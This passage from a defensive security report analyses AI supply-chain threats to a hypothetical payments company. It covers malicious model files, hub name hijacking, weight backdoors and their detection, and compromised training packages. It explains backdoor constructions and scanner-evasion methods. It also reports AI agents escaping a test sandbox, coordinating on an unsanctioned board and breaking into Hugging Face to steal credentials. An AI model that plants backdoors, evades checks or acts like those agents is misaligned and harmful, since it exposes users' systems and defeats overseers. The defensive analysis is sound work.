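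Having different people write the prompts and rate the answers doesn't require an estimate of *K*. Rando and Tramèr suggest this in a footnote, noting that the same person did both jobs in the Anthropic data. The payments company could also assign comparisons at random, so that nobody can arrange to rate every task containing a trigger. For the refund library, though, the company would first have to find a second contractor who knows how the library works.

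## Pretrained weights downloaded from public model hubs

The payments company can ask its data team about a suspicious file or its labelling manager about a contractor, but it has nobody to ask about its pretrained weights, because strangers trained them and the company downloaded them from a public hub. The hub is a controller outside the company's authority. It decides which uploads to flag, who may use an account name and where an old address redirects. The training engineer sees the model's name, description and download count, and perhaps a label from the hub's scanners. The engineer's control action is to adopt the model by loading the file and fine-tuning from it.

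People often confuse two threats from a downloaded weights file. The file may contain a program that runs when someone opens it, or it may contain only numbers, as it should, but those numbers make up a model with a backdoor.

| | Hostile code in the file | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | When somebody loads the file | When the model receives the trigger |
| What it can affect | Anything the loading program has access to | Anything the model's outputs can change |
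| Effect of switching to a format that holds only numbers | Removes the code | None |

At the payments company, hostile code could expose access keys within seconds (H2). A backdoor may stay dormant for months, and it leads to H4, in which an unapproved assistant can change payment code.

### Files that run code when loaded

A model in memory is a set of arrays of numbers, arranged in layers. Saving the model converts this structure into a string of bytes (serialisation), and loading it rebuilds the structure. Many models are saved in *pickle*, a format built into Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out in order.

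*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes how loading a model file can run operating system commands. One instruction in the file makes the interpreter fetch a named function from a software library, and a later one makes it call that function with values stored in the file. In a legitimate file, these functions build arrays. But the interpreter will also fetch a function that passes commands to the operating system, which then run with the permissions of whoever loaded the file. The rest of the file can still produce a working model, so the engineer may notice nothing.

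Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) found in *Models Are Codes* that more than 55% of the models on Hugging Face used pickle or a close relative in July 2024. They attribute pickle's danger to its flexibility, since a format that can rebuild any Python object can also run code. Hugging Face developed *safetensors* without that flexibility. A safetensors file has a header listing each array's name, number type and shape, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to carry out.

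A backdoor in the weights survives conversion from pickle to safetensors, because the same numbers produce the same outputs. An engineer also has to load the pickle file once to convert it, and should do so on an isolated machine that holds no keys or customer data.

### Hostile files on hubs, and the scanners that miss them

Zhao and colleagues ran their scanner for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They found 91 malicious models among 705,991. Of these, 76 used pickle formats and 15 used a feature of the machine-learning library Keras that can carry code. Some were harmless demonstrations by researchers, but others opened a *reverse shell*, a connection from the victim's machine that lets an attacker give it commands. One account had uploaded ten of these reverse-shell models, and their code resembled a sample that the security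 company JFrog had reported earlier.

Two later searches covered newer uploads. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) flagged 23 of 77,974 models as suspicious, all from pages last updated in 2025. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and none among 40,000 on two other hubs. The rates for the earlier search and these two are roughly one in 7,800, one in 3,400 and one in 2,600. They don't establish a trend, because the researchers used different tools and definitions of a hostile file.

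Ali and Case single out two of their 41 as real-world malware. One was presented as a version of the Qwen2 language model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10 kilobytes. It opened a reverse shell. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of the hub's scanners flagged it, though checking the file size would have exposed it. The other was disguised as an add-on for fine-tuned models. It collected details of the machine, including environment variables, which often contain access keys, and sent them to outside servers.

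Hugging Face runs five scanners on uploads, according to Pradhan and colleagues. Most pickle scanners read the file without running it and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Ali and Case tried four such scanners on their 41 malicious models.

| Scanner | Malicious models found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 23 | 56% |
| Fickling | 33 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 93% |

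The scanners missed files that called functions absent from their lists, and some could not open certain compressed formats. Researchers had already published these weaknesses. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) counted 22 ways that common machine-learning software loads pickle files, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. It also listed 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, 89% of which got past the best scanner. One attack in *ShadowPickle* evaded detection 63% of the time across ten scanners. It also defeated the restricted loading mode in PyTorch, the most common machine-learning library. That mode is on by default and is supposed to accept only weights.

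Longer lists would flag more hostile files but also more harmless ones. In a sample of 10,000 models, the four tools together flagged 565, of which Ali and Case confirmed 8 as malicious. With about 70 false alarms for each malicious model, an engineer would soon stop reading the warnings.

Their own tool loads each model in isolation and monitors the system calls it makes. The tool raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models in a separate benchmark, but it caught only 5 of the 8 malicious models in the sample, partly because two files crashed before their code could run. The count of 41 is therefore probably too low.

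A rule that the company loads only safetensors files avoids these judgements, but it excludes some models that exist only in other formats. The rule also has to cover any program files stored beside the weights, since a loading library may run them if the user allows it.

Few developers seem to apply such rules. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, found 3,757 of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged in use in public code. They then mined 1,156 program files for recurring patterns in how developers used the models, and none of the patterns included a check on where the model came from. A flag doesn't prove that anyone has exploited the reported vulnerability, so these projects are not necessarily infected. But the flags did not stop people from using the models. One flagged classifier had more than 655,000 downloads and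 had served as the starting point for 24 fine-tuned models.

### Account names that change hands

A program usually fetches a model from Hugging Face by its address, which consists of an account name and a model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, point out that when an owner deletes an account, somebody else can register the account name and upload a different model under the old model name. Every program that still uses the address then downloads the new model.

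After a simple deletion, downloads fail until somebody takes over the name, so the people who maintain those programs may notice. They get no such warning if the owner first transferred the model to another account, perhaps after a merger, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one and downloads keep working. Once a newcomer registers the old name, the redirection stops and requests to the old address return the newcomer's model.

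Saraf and Balassiano, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. For each test, the researchers registered an abandoned account name, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, and gained access to the environment where the service ran it. Google had marked its model as verified for deployment. After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models without an owner. The researchers also found thousands of public code projects that used addresses anyone could claim.

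The payments company's training engineer could run the same download command every month, and it could become unsafe from one month to the next. In the engineer's process model, the name identifies a particular publisher. Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting an exact version of the model. The version's identifier depends on its contents, so a newcomer's upload under the same name would not match and the download would fail. They also recommend keeping a checked copy in a trusted place, such as the company's own registry.

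### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An attacker who controlled the hub itself would not need an abandoned name. In July 2026, AI agents got part of the way to such control when they broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym, and the agents got out of a test environment that was supposed to have no free internet access. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board OpenAI had not sanctioned, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

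The agents got in through datasets, which Hugging Face's machines process automatically after upload. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of those machines, took passwords and keys for internal systems, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one group of servers. They also changed some private source code and proposed the change, but it was never released.

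Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models and that its published software packages were clean when checked. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), adds that the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. These statements depend on the about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face could reconstruct. A customer who had recorded a model's hash before July could check independently whether the file had changed.

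An attacker who finds credentials with write access to a respected account could probably replace its models without breaking into the hub. OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform.

### How backdoored weights are made and inherited

Geigel hid a Trojan in a neural network in 2013, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026). Gu and colleagues' *BadNets* (2017) linked this kind of attack to outsourced training and shared models, and much of the later research builds on that paper. An attacker can take a sound model, continue training it on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned examples, and publish the result as an improved version. Because the attacker controls the training and has no data team to get past, they can use as many poisoned examples as they need.

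Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives when somebody adapts the model. They took their backdoored network for US road signs, kept the early layers, which detect visual features, and retrained the final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The trigger still reduced the new network's accuracy by 25% on average, because the early layers still reacted to it and the new final layers relied on their output.

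The payments company's fine-tuning can change many more of the weights, so the Swedish result may not apply. But the company's code examples are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the backdoor may still pass into the assistant and anything the company later builds from it.

*You Are the Trigger*, citing work from 2026, notes that fine-tuning itself can be the trigger. In that case, the downloaded model behaves normally until a customer fine-tunes it, so the company would have to inspect the weights after fine-tuning as well as before.

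### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that inspection must fail in certain cases. Their attacker trains a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the attacker change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one.

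"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to hide a backdoor in any classifier from an inspector who can run the classifier but not read its weights. The attacker adds a part to the network that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, and the network changes its answer only if it does. To find an input on which the original and backdoored networks differ, the inspector would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as cryptographers generally believe. An inspector who could read the weights might notice the added part.

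Hiding a backdoor from somebody who has both the weights and the training data is harder, and the proof covers only simple networks. In the main example, the first layer computes a set of features from the input *x*:

> φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The training program chooses gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never changes them. It learns only a weight for each feature, and the sign of the weighted sum determines the class. The attacker picks a secret vector *s* and chooses each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. This flips the sign of every feature and therefore of the sum, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

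An inspector would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to distinguish these gᵢ from honestly sampled ones. The proof assumes that no efficient program can solve it, an assumption related to those behind lattice cryptography. The attacker tampers only with the choice of random numbers and follows the normal training procedure after that, so an auditor who repeated the training with the same numbers would reproduce the backdoor exactly.

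Developers of large language models train nearly all the weights in many layers, so this second proof does not apply to those models. Neither proof implies that a backdoor made by ordinary poisoning is hard to find, because both concern backdoors that an attacker deliberately builds to be hidden. The proofs rule out a scanner that can clear every possible model, but not scanners that catch the backdoors attackers usually make.

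### What inspection finds now

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on language models' memorisation of parts of their training data, including poisoned examples. It has the suspect model generate text without a prompt and searches the output for possible triggers. The user does not need to know the trigger or what the backdoor does. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) calculates which word or part of a word is most likely to belong to a trigger from the suspect model's weights, without running the model.

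Other methods monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to recognise the activity that precedes bad behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break the activity down into separate features. These methods can recognise a trigger in use even if nobody has already found it, but they must run for as long as the model is in service.

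The table gives their results. The figures for Microsoft's scanner and probes come from the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. AUROC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and 13 clean models | Found 36, with no false alarms |
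| Microsoft's scanner | 6 models with backdoors that produce insecure code | Found a working trigger in most, but not all |
| Khilar's calculation | 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models | Ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 |
| Probes | Research models with deliberate backdoors | AUROC above 99% |
| Sparse autoencoders | Models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and known triggers | Almost perfect separation of triggered prompts |

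The fixed-output result is encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to establish the rate of false alarms. Even if the rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. A backdoor that makes an assistant skip an authorisation check is closer to the insecure-code test, where the output varies. Microsoft tested models with at most 14 billion parameters.

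Triggers that consist of a subject or a manner of speaking are harder to recover than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to people who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

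Attackers can also train a model to evade a known test. Khilar examined eight models trained with a penalty against detection. The trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in at least one place in each model's weights. Another weakness is that some detectors need examples of the backdoors they are looking for. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a detector that compares a model's weight changes with reference sets. It needed backdoored references to detect triggers, and even with them its AUROC was only 0.72.

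So a positive scan is a good reason to reject a model, but the value of a clean scan depends on the type of backdoor. Suppose the payments company thinks there is a 1% chance that a model contains a fixed-output backdoor. With the detection rate in Microsoft's test, a clean scan would reduce this to about 0.12%. If the company is instead worried about a trigger like the Harry Potter one, a clean scan should leave the estimate close to 1%.

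### What a signature proves

A publisher can sign a model by computing a hash of each file and signing the hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly these files. Meiklejohn and colleagues, whom Nguyen and colleagues cite, proposed such signatures for models because models have a supply-chain problem similar to that of software packages.

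A signature would expose several attacks on hubs, because someone who takes over a deleted account name, steals a user's hub password or breaks into the hub does not have the original publisher's private key. But the company must get the public key from somewhere other than the model's page, since an intruder who can replace the file can also replace a key displayed beside it.

A signature does not prove that the weights are sound. A publisher who plants a backdoor can sign the result, and so can an honest publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the original developer's signature no longer matches an adapted copy. The person who made the copy can sign it, but the company also needs a provenance record that identifies the original model.

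### Unsafe control actions in adopting a model

Crombie and Byrne's rule on acquiring models, which requires a security scan, is the closest published precedent for these constraints. The unsafe control actions are new.

| The training engineer... | Hazard | Security constraint | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| loads a file containing hostile code on a machine that holds access keys | H2 | The training job must accept only formats that cannot carry code, and the engineer must convert other files on an isolated machine | Flaws in the loading program |
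| downloads a model by name after somebody else has taken over the name | H2, H4 | The training job must use a stored copy whose hash matches the one recorded at review | A file that was already bad at review |
| starts fine-tuning from weights whose backdoor will survive it | H4 | The company must inspect the weights before and after fine-tuning, and reject any model with a suspected trigger | Backdoors that inspection misses |
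| adopts a fine-tuned copy without knowing which models it came from | H4 | Each model's provenance record must list every earlier model in the chain | Publishers who give a false history |
| keeps using a model after its publisher or the hub has reported a compromise | H4, H5 | A named person must follow these reports, and the company must know which assistants use each model | Compromises that nobody has discovered |

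The company can enforce the rules on formats and hashes with a program. It has no comparable way to enforce the rule on backdoored weights, so it also has to decide which publishers to trust. Suppose the engineer is choosing between a developer's original release and a stranger's fine-tuned copy that scores two points higher on a coding test. The copy could contain any backdoor in the original as well as one the stranger added. The company plans to fine-tune the model on its own code anyway, which may make up the two-point difference.

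## Compromised training software and infrastructure

Even if the payments company has clean data, honest ratings and a sound pretrained model, the training engineer still needs software to turn them into the assistant. One library feeds the data to the training job, another calculates the errors and updates the weights, and a third spreads the work over a cluster of processors. People outside the company wrote most of this code.

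In the control structure, training software both carries out the engineer's commands and produces the logs, error curves and processor readings the engineer uses to judge the result. In a plant, a valve and a gauge usually do these jobs separately, so an operator can check one against the other. In a training job, an attacker who alters one library may control both functions. The altered library could train the assistant on examples that nobody approved while writing a normal error curve to the log.

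### Packages that stole keys and computing power

Python developers install most of their libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. PyTorch kept torchtriton, a component of its nightly test version, in its own index. In December 2022 somebody registered a false package under the same name on PyPI, and the standard installer gave PyPI precedence. PyTorch warned everyone who had installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December. The false package sent out environment variables, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, but only if a program imported it. PyTorch did not import it by default, and the stable releases were unaffected. According to Wiz (2022), the false package's creator denied malicious intent and said the data had since been deleted.

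The attack on Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, went through the project's build system. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker tampered with a cache that the project's automated builds used, so the malicious code entered during the build. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) records that the first bad version appeared on 4 December 2024 and stayed up for about 12 hours, and that the second stayed up for one hour. On 7 December the attacker published two more with an old access token that the project had never revoked. Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the library had almost 60 million lifetime downloads. The first bad version downloaded a cryptocurrency miner, so the attacker was after computing power.

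In 2026 attackers mostly wanted credentials. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that gives programs a single interface to many suppliers' models and had more than 95 million downloads a month. The code collected credentials, spread through clusters and installed a persistent backdoor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026). PyPI quarantined the versions after about 40 minutes.

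In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write that their build ran a security scanner called Trivy without pinning its version, so it picked up a release that attackers had compromised. Every build step shared one environment, so the scanner could read the passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The project ran the scanner for feedback, but the compromised version gave the attackers a control action, the power to publish a release.

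PyTorch Lightning, a framework that organises training runs, is closer to the training engineer's work. On 30 April somebody published two versions containing code that gathered developers' credentials and used them to publish more infected packages. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) attributes the release to a compromised publisher account, but Lightning AI's advisory, in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), left the root cause open. The versions were live for 42 minutes, according to a Hacker News report summarised by Machine Herald (2026).

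Short exposures can still reach many machines. Lightning averaged 311,000 downloads a day (Hopper, 2026, *Lightning Got Owned*), or about 9,000 in 42 minutes. LiteLLM's monthly figure implies about 88,000 in 40 minutes. Both are rough upper estimates, because many of those downloads would have been of older versions.

LiteLLM's developers tightened their build after March, but on 21 October their own pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). Attackers had used stolen GitHub access tokens to push and approve the packages, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026), though LiteLLM later corrected parts of its early account of the attack. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes code that stole credentials and could load further programs from outside.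 The code used Python's startup hooks, which run whenever Python starts, even in programs that never use LiteLLM.

In November attackers hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents, and published two malicious versions about half an hour apart (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). The malicious code also ran every time Python started. It looked for keys to Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub's build service, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*.

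### Open Ray clusters

Ray is a widely used open-source program that divides AI work among many machines. Anyone who can reach its dashboard can submit a job, and Ray runs it without requiring a password. Its developer, Anyscale, regards this as intended behaviour and tells users to keep Ray inside a protected network. Many users have not done so, partly because the settings in common set-up guides opened the dashboard to every network the machine was on.

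Oligo Security found evidence of attacks going back to 5 September 2023, and by March 2024 it had found hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and stole password hashes. The machines also held database passwords, cloud keys and Hugging Face tokens that would have let an intruder overwrite published models.

A new wave of attacks came to light in November 2025 and may have begun in September 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) counted more than 230,000 Ray servers that attackers could reach over the internet, whether or not they had taken them over. Some were decoys set up by researchers. On one compromised cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% use of the graphics processors while a hidden miner was using 23.9 gigabytes of their memory. The attackers had corrupted both the action and the feedback. A power meter or the processor maker's own monitoring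 tool might have shown the load.

The attackers also used Ray's feedback. When a job failed, they read the error in Ray's job history, corrected their code and tried again.

Attackers later exploited a second flaw in Ray. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026, according to Field Effect (2026). Users could remove it by upgrading to Ray 2.52.0, and The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that CISA gave federal agencies three days to do so.

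### No documented change to a model

None of these incidents includes a documented case of an attacker altering a model. The attackers took secrets, computing power or both. OECD's incident database entry *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) lists tampering with AI models among the effects of the first Ray campaign. But Oligo Security, which investigated the attacks, wrote only that an attacker could have affected a model, and gave no example of an altered one.

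Keys and computing power are probably more attractive because an attacker can sell or use them immediately, while a backdoored model benefits the attacker only if somebody deploys it somewhere useful. The record may also be incomplete. A cryptocurrency miner uses electricity and a stolen key eventually shows up in access logs, but changed weights look like any others, and few of the victims would have had a way to check them.

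Attackers can also use stolen keys to attack a model. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on the platforms that automate machine-learning work, from data collection to monitoring. It cites research by IBM's X-Force team showing that an attacker with valid credentials could poison training data and steal models on Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI and BigML. The code in Microsoft's Agent Framework searched for Azure credentials. Other entry points in the survey include malicious scripts in shared notebooks and a misconfiguration that exposed the private code of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. The survey is less reliable on Ray. It values the data taken in the first campaign at more than $1 billion, but Oligo Security estimated that the machines and computing power were worth almost $1 billion.

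### Training code that plants a backdoor

Researchers have shown what an attacker could do with the same access. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered only the code that calculates the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. At each step, the altered code copies some of the current examples, adds a trigger and the attacker's labels, and calculates a second loss on the copies. The program then trains on a weighted sum:

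> ℓ = α₀ ℓ(ordinary) + α₁ ℓ(backdoor)

The code recalculates the weights α₀ and α₁ as training proceeds, so the model learns both tasks well. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model. The poisoned examples exist only in memory, so the payments company's data team would not find them in the dataset. The demonstrations included image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million pictures, and a model that judged film reviews. The trigger for the film-review model was a director's name, which an ordinary reviewer could type without knowing about the backdoor.

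An attacker who controls the data loader, the program that feeds examples to the training job, may be able to compromise a model by changing only the order of the examples. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) did this by grouping clean examples so that their combined effect on the weights resembled that of poisoned ones. The attack could slow learning, undo it or plant a backdoor in small image classifiers. The hash of every file would still match, because the attack doesn't alter the files.

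After training, a compiler translates the model into efficient instructions for a particular processor. *ImpNet* (Clifford and colleagues, 2022) inserts a backdoor during that translation, so neither the training data nor the original weights contain any trace of it. An attacker can also exploit an uncompromised compiler, because compilation slightly changes the model's arithmetic. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on six models and three unmodified compilers, with triggers that did nothing before compilation and worked every time afterwards. If the payments company's evaluators test the original weights but the service runs a compiled copy, they could miss either kind of backdoor.

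All these demonstrations used image classifiers or fairly small language models. They show that the access is enough in principle, but not how reliably the attacks would work in a long training run for a large language model.

### The incidents in the company's control loops

The table applies each attack to the payments company. The unsafe control actions are new and do not come from a published analysis. As before, H2 is the exposure of customers' records or access keys, and H4 is an unapproved assistant that can change payment code.

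| Attack | Loop | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly | Training | The training engineer installs a package from PyPI when a stranger there has taken the name of a component kept elsewhere | H2 |
| Ultralytics | Training | The training engineer starts a job with a release that contains code absent from its source | H2, H4 |
| Ray | Training | The training engineer keeps a cluster running while anyone on the internet can submit jobs to it | H2, H4 |
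| PyTorch Lightning | Training | The training engineer upgrades the framework while its newest release contains code that steals keys | H2 |
| LiteLLM, March | Registry | The registry administrator runs a compromised scanner where it can read the registry's release keys | H2, H4 |
| LiteLLM, October | Registry | The registry administrator promotes a version that the company's own pipeline built from altered code and signed | H4 |
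| Agent Framework | Registry | The registry administrator updates the software that runs the assistant to a release that steals keys | H2 |
| Altered loss code | Training | The training engineer starts a run whose loss code also trains a backdoor | H4 |
| Altered compiler | Evaluation | The release manager approves weights whose compiled copy behaves in unapproved ways | H4 |

Cryptocurrency mining is the best-documented effect of the Ultralytics and Ray attacks, but it does not fit the company's hazards well unless the mining slows the cluster so much that the engineer cuts safety training short. The company's list of losses does not include its own computing bill. If stakeholders would not accept a large theft of computing power, the analyst should add it as a loss.

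### Pinned versions, isolated builds and signed records

*Pinning* a dependency means naming the exact version to install, preferably with a hash of its contents, so that the installer rejects anything else. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs to run, used pinned dependencies, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the March attack did not affect the image's users. Pinning would also have blocked the fake torchtriton package, provided someone had recorded the real package's hash.

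A pin protects the company only until somebody changes it, so Dholakia and Jaff plan a cooling-off period before adopting a new version. A one-week wait would have outlasted the false torchtriton, which was available for about five days, and the other malicious packages with known durations, which were available for hours or minutes. The wait works because other people install the new version first and discover the problem. A week would have been too short for the XZ Utils backdoor, and waiting conflicts with urgent repairs, such as the upgrade to Ray 2.52.0 that US agencies had three days to install. The company therefore needs a named person who can waive the wait for a security fix, though an attacker may well try to disguise a malicious release as one.

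*Isolated builds* limit what one compromised component can reach. After March, LiteLLM's developers began separating unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, so that a scanner could no longer read the publishing passwords. They also started replacing permanent passwords with short-lived ones. The equivalent constraint at the payments company is that the training job must run on machines that hold no customer data or registry keys and can't open connections to the internet. Code that steals keys would then find few and couldn't send them out. Isolation wouldn't stop altered loss code, which needs access only to the training job.

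Signed provenance records show how software was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets requirements for these records and for the services that produce them. Its first build level requires a provenance record to exist. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record. The third requires the service to keep the signing key away from the build's own steps and to isolate builds from one another, which includes preventing one build from putting false entries in another's cache (the Ultralytics attacker got in through a cache).

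In the Ultralytics case, the first two malicious releases had genuine provenance records because the project's real build process had made them. Investigators could tell from these records that the code must have entered through the source or the build rather than through a stolen token, which narrowed the search. The later two releases had no such records, so an installer that required them would have refused both. LiteLLM's October release was also signed, and the signature correctly identified the pipeline that the attackers were using.

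OpenSSF's *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from an open-source security foundation, proposes extending SLSA and the signing tool Sigstore to machine learning. The payments company's record of a training run would list hashes of the dataset, the starting weights, the training code, every installed package and the finished weights, along with the settings and the order of the examples. The service that runs the job must write this record, because a compromised training library could otherwise supply false hashes. If someone later reports a bad release, as Lightning AI did, the company can look up which assistants it trained with that version.

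### Repeating a training run

Software developers can check for tampering by building a program twice, on independent machines, and comparing the files. If the files are identical, an attacker could have tampered with the build only by compromising both machines in the same way. Repeating a training run seldom produces identical files, even when nobody has interfered with it.

One reason is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of its steps. In the common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add up thousands of numbers at once, and the order can vary from run to run. Using a different type or number of processors also changes the order. Each training update starts from the result of the one before, so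 tiny differences grow.

Large training runs also stop and restart. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors. Repeating such a run to check it would cost roughly as much as the original, and few developers would pay that much.

Training can be repeated exactly on a smaller scale. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) did this across three types of graphics processor, for an image classifier and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. They calculated at higher precision, rounded the results and recorded the rounding decisions for values close to a rounding boundary. Companies now often fine-tune models a hundred times larger than that version of GPT-2.

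For larger runs, a developer can repeat only a sample of the training. In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which examples were used between saves. A checker then repeats the training from one saved set of weights to the next and measures how far the result is from the saved version. Suppose the payments company divides a run into 200 segments and repeats 10 at random, for about 5% of the original cost. Loss code that plants a backdoor throughout the run would affect all 10. If the code were active in only 5 of the 200 segments, the company would have about a 23% chance of repeating at least one of them.

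Even if the company repeats a segment, it may not notice the difference. Repeats differ slightly even without tampering, so the company has to set a threshold for suspicious gaps, and an attacker could try to keep each change below it. The company can estimate the normal gap by repeating the same segment several times on one installation before comparing it with another. It can also run the loss code on a fixed set of examples and compare the resulting weight updates with those from a trusted copy. This test takes seconds, though malicious code might recognise it and behave normally.

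This check works only if the second installation is independent of the first. If both machines install the same altered library, their results will match, and the company will become more confident in a backdoored assistant. The engineer could use an older version of the framework for the repeat, or write a simple loss function from scratch. Because the payments company is fine-tuning an existing model rather than pretraining one, it can probably afford to repeat the entire run this way before an important release.

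## Evaluations, model registries and release decisions

Repeating a training run can confirm which data and code produced the assistant's weights, but the payments company still has to decide whether to put the assistant into service. The evaluators test a candidate, say version 12, and send the results to the release manager, who approves the candidate. The registry administrator records the approval and moves the "production" label from version 11 to version 12. A deployment tool then looks up which version has the label, fetches its files and loads them into the service.

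Even if everyone in this loop makes a reasonable decision, the company can still end up in H4, where an unapproved assistant can change payment code, or in H5, where the company can't withdraw the assistant quickly.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The tests cannot reveal the fault | Version 12 has a backdoor, and no test question contains the trigger |
| Somebody alters the result | An edited grading program counts failed security tests as passes |
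| The service runs something else | Somebody changes the files or the label after the evaluators have finished |
| Withdrawal comes too late | The monitoring team notices odd code after version 12 has already changed the payment software |

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose that each test question contains the trigger with probability *q*, independently of the others. A single question lacks the trigger with probability 1 − q, so the probability that all *N* questions lack it is:

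> (1 − q)^N

If the trigger appears in one question in a million and the evaluators ask 100,000 questions, there is about a 90% chance that they never see it. They would need to ask about three million questions to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

The true odds are probably worse, because the assistant also has to misbehave when it meets the trigger, and somebody has to notice. If that happens only half the time, the chance of missing the backdoor rises to 0.95. Test questions are also seldom independent. If the evaluators produced their 100,000 questions by rewording 1,000 old bug reports, and none of those reports contains the trigger, the reworded versions probably don't either.

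The release manager therefore learns very little about backdoors from a pass. If the manager thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance of a backdoor with this trigger, 100,000 clean results should lower the estimate only to about 0.91%. An attacker who can file a bug report can put the trigger in it, rather than wait for a one-in-a-million coincidence.

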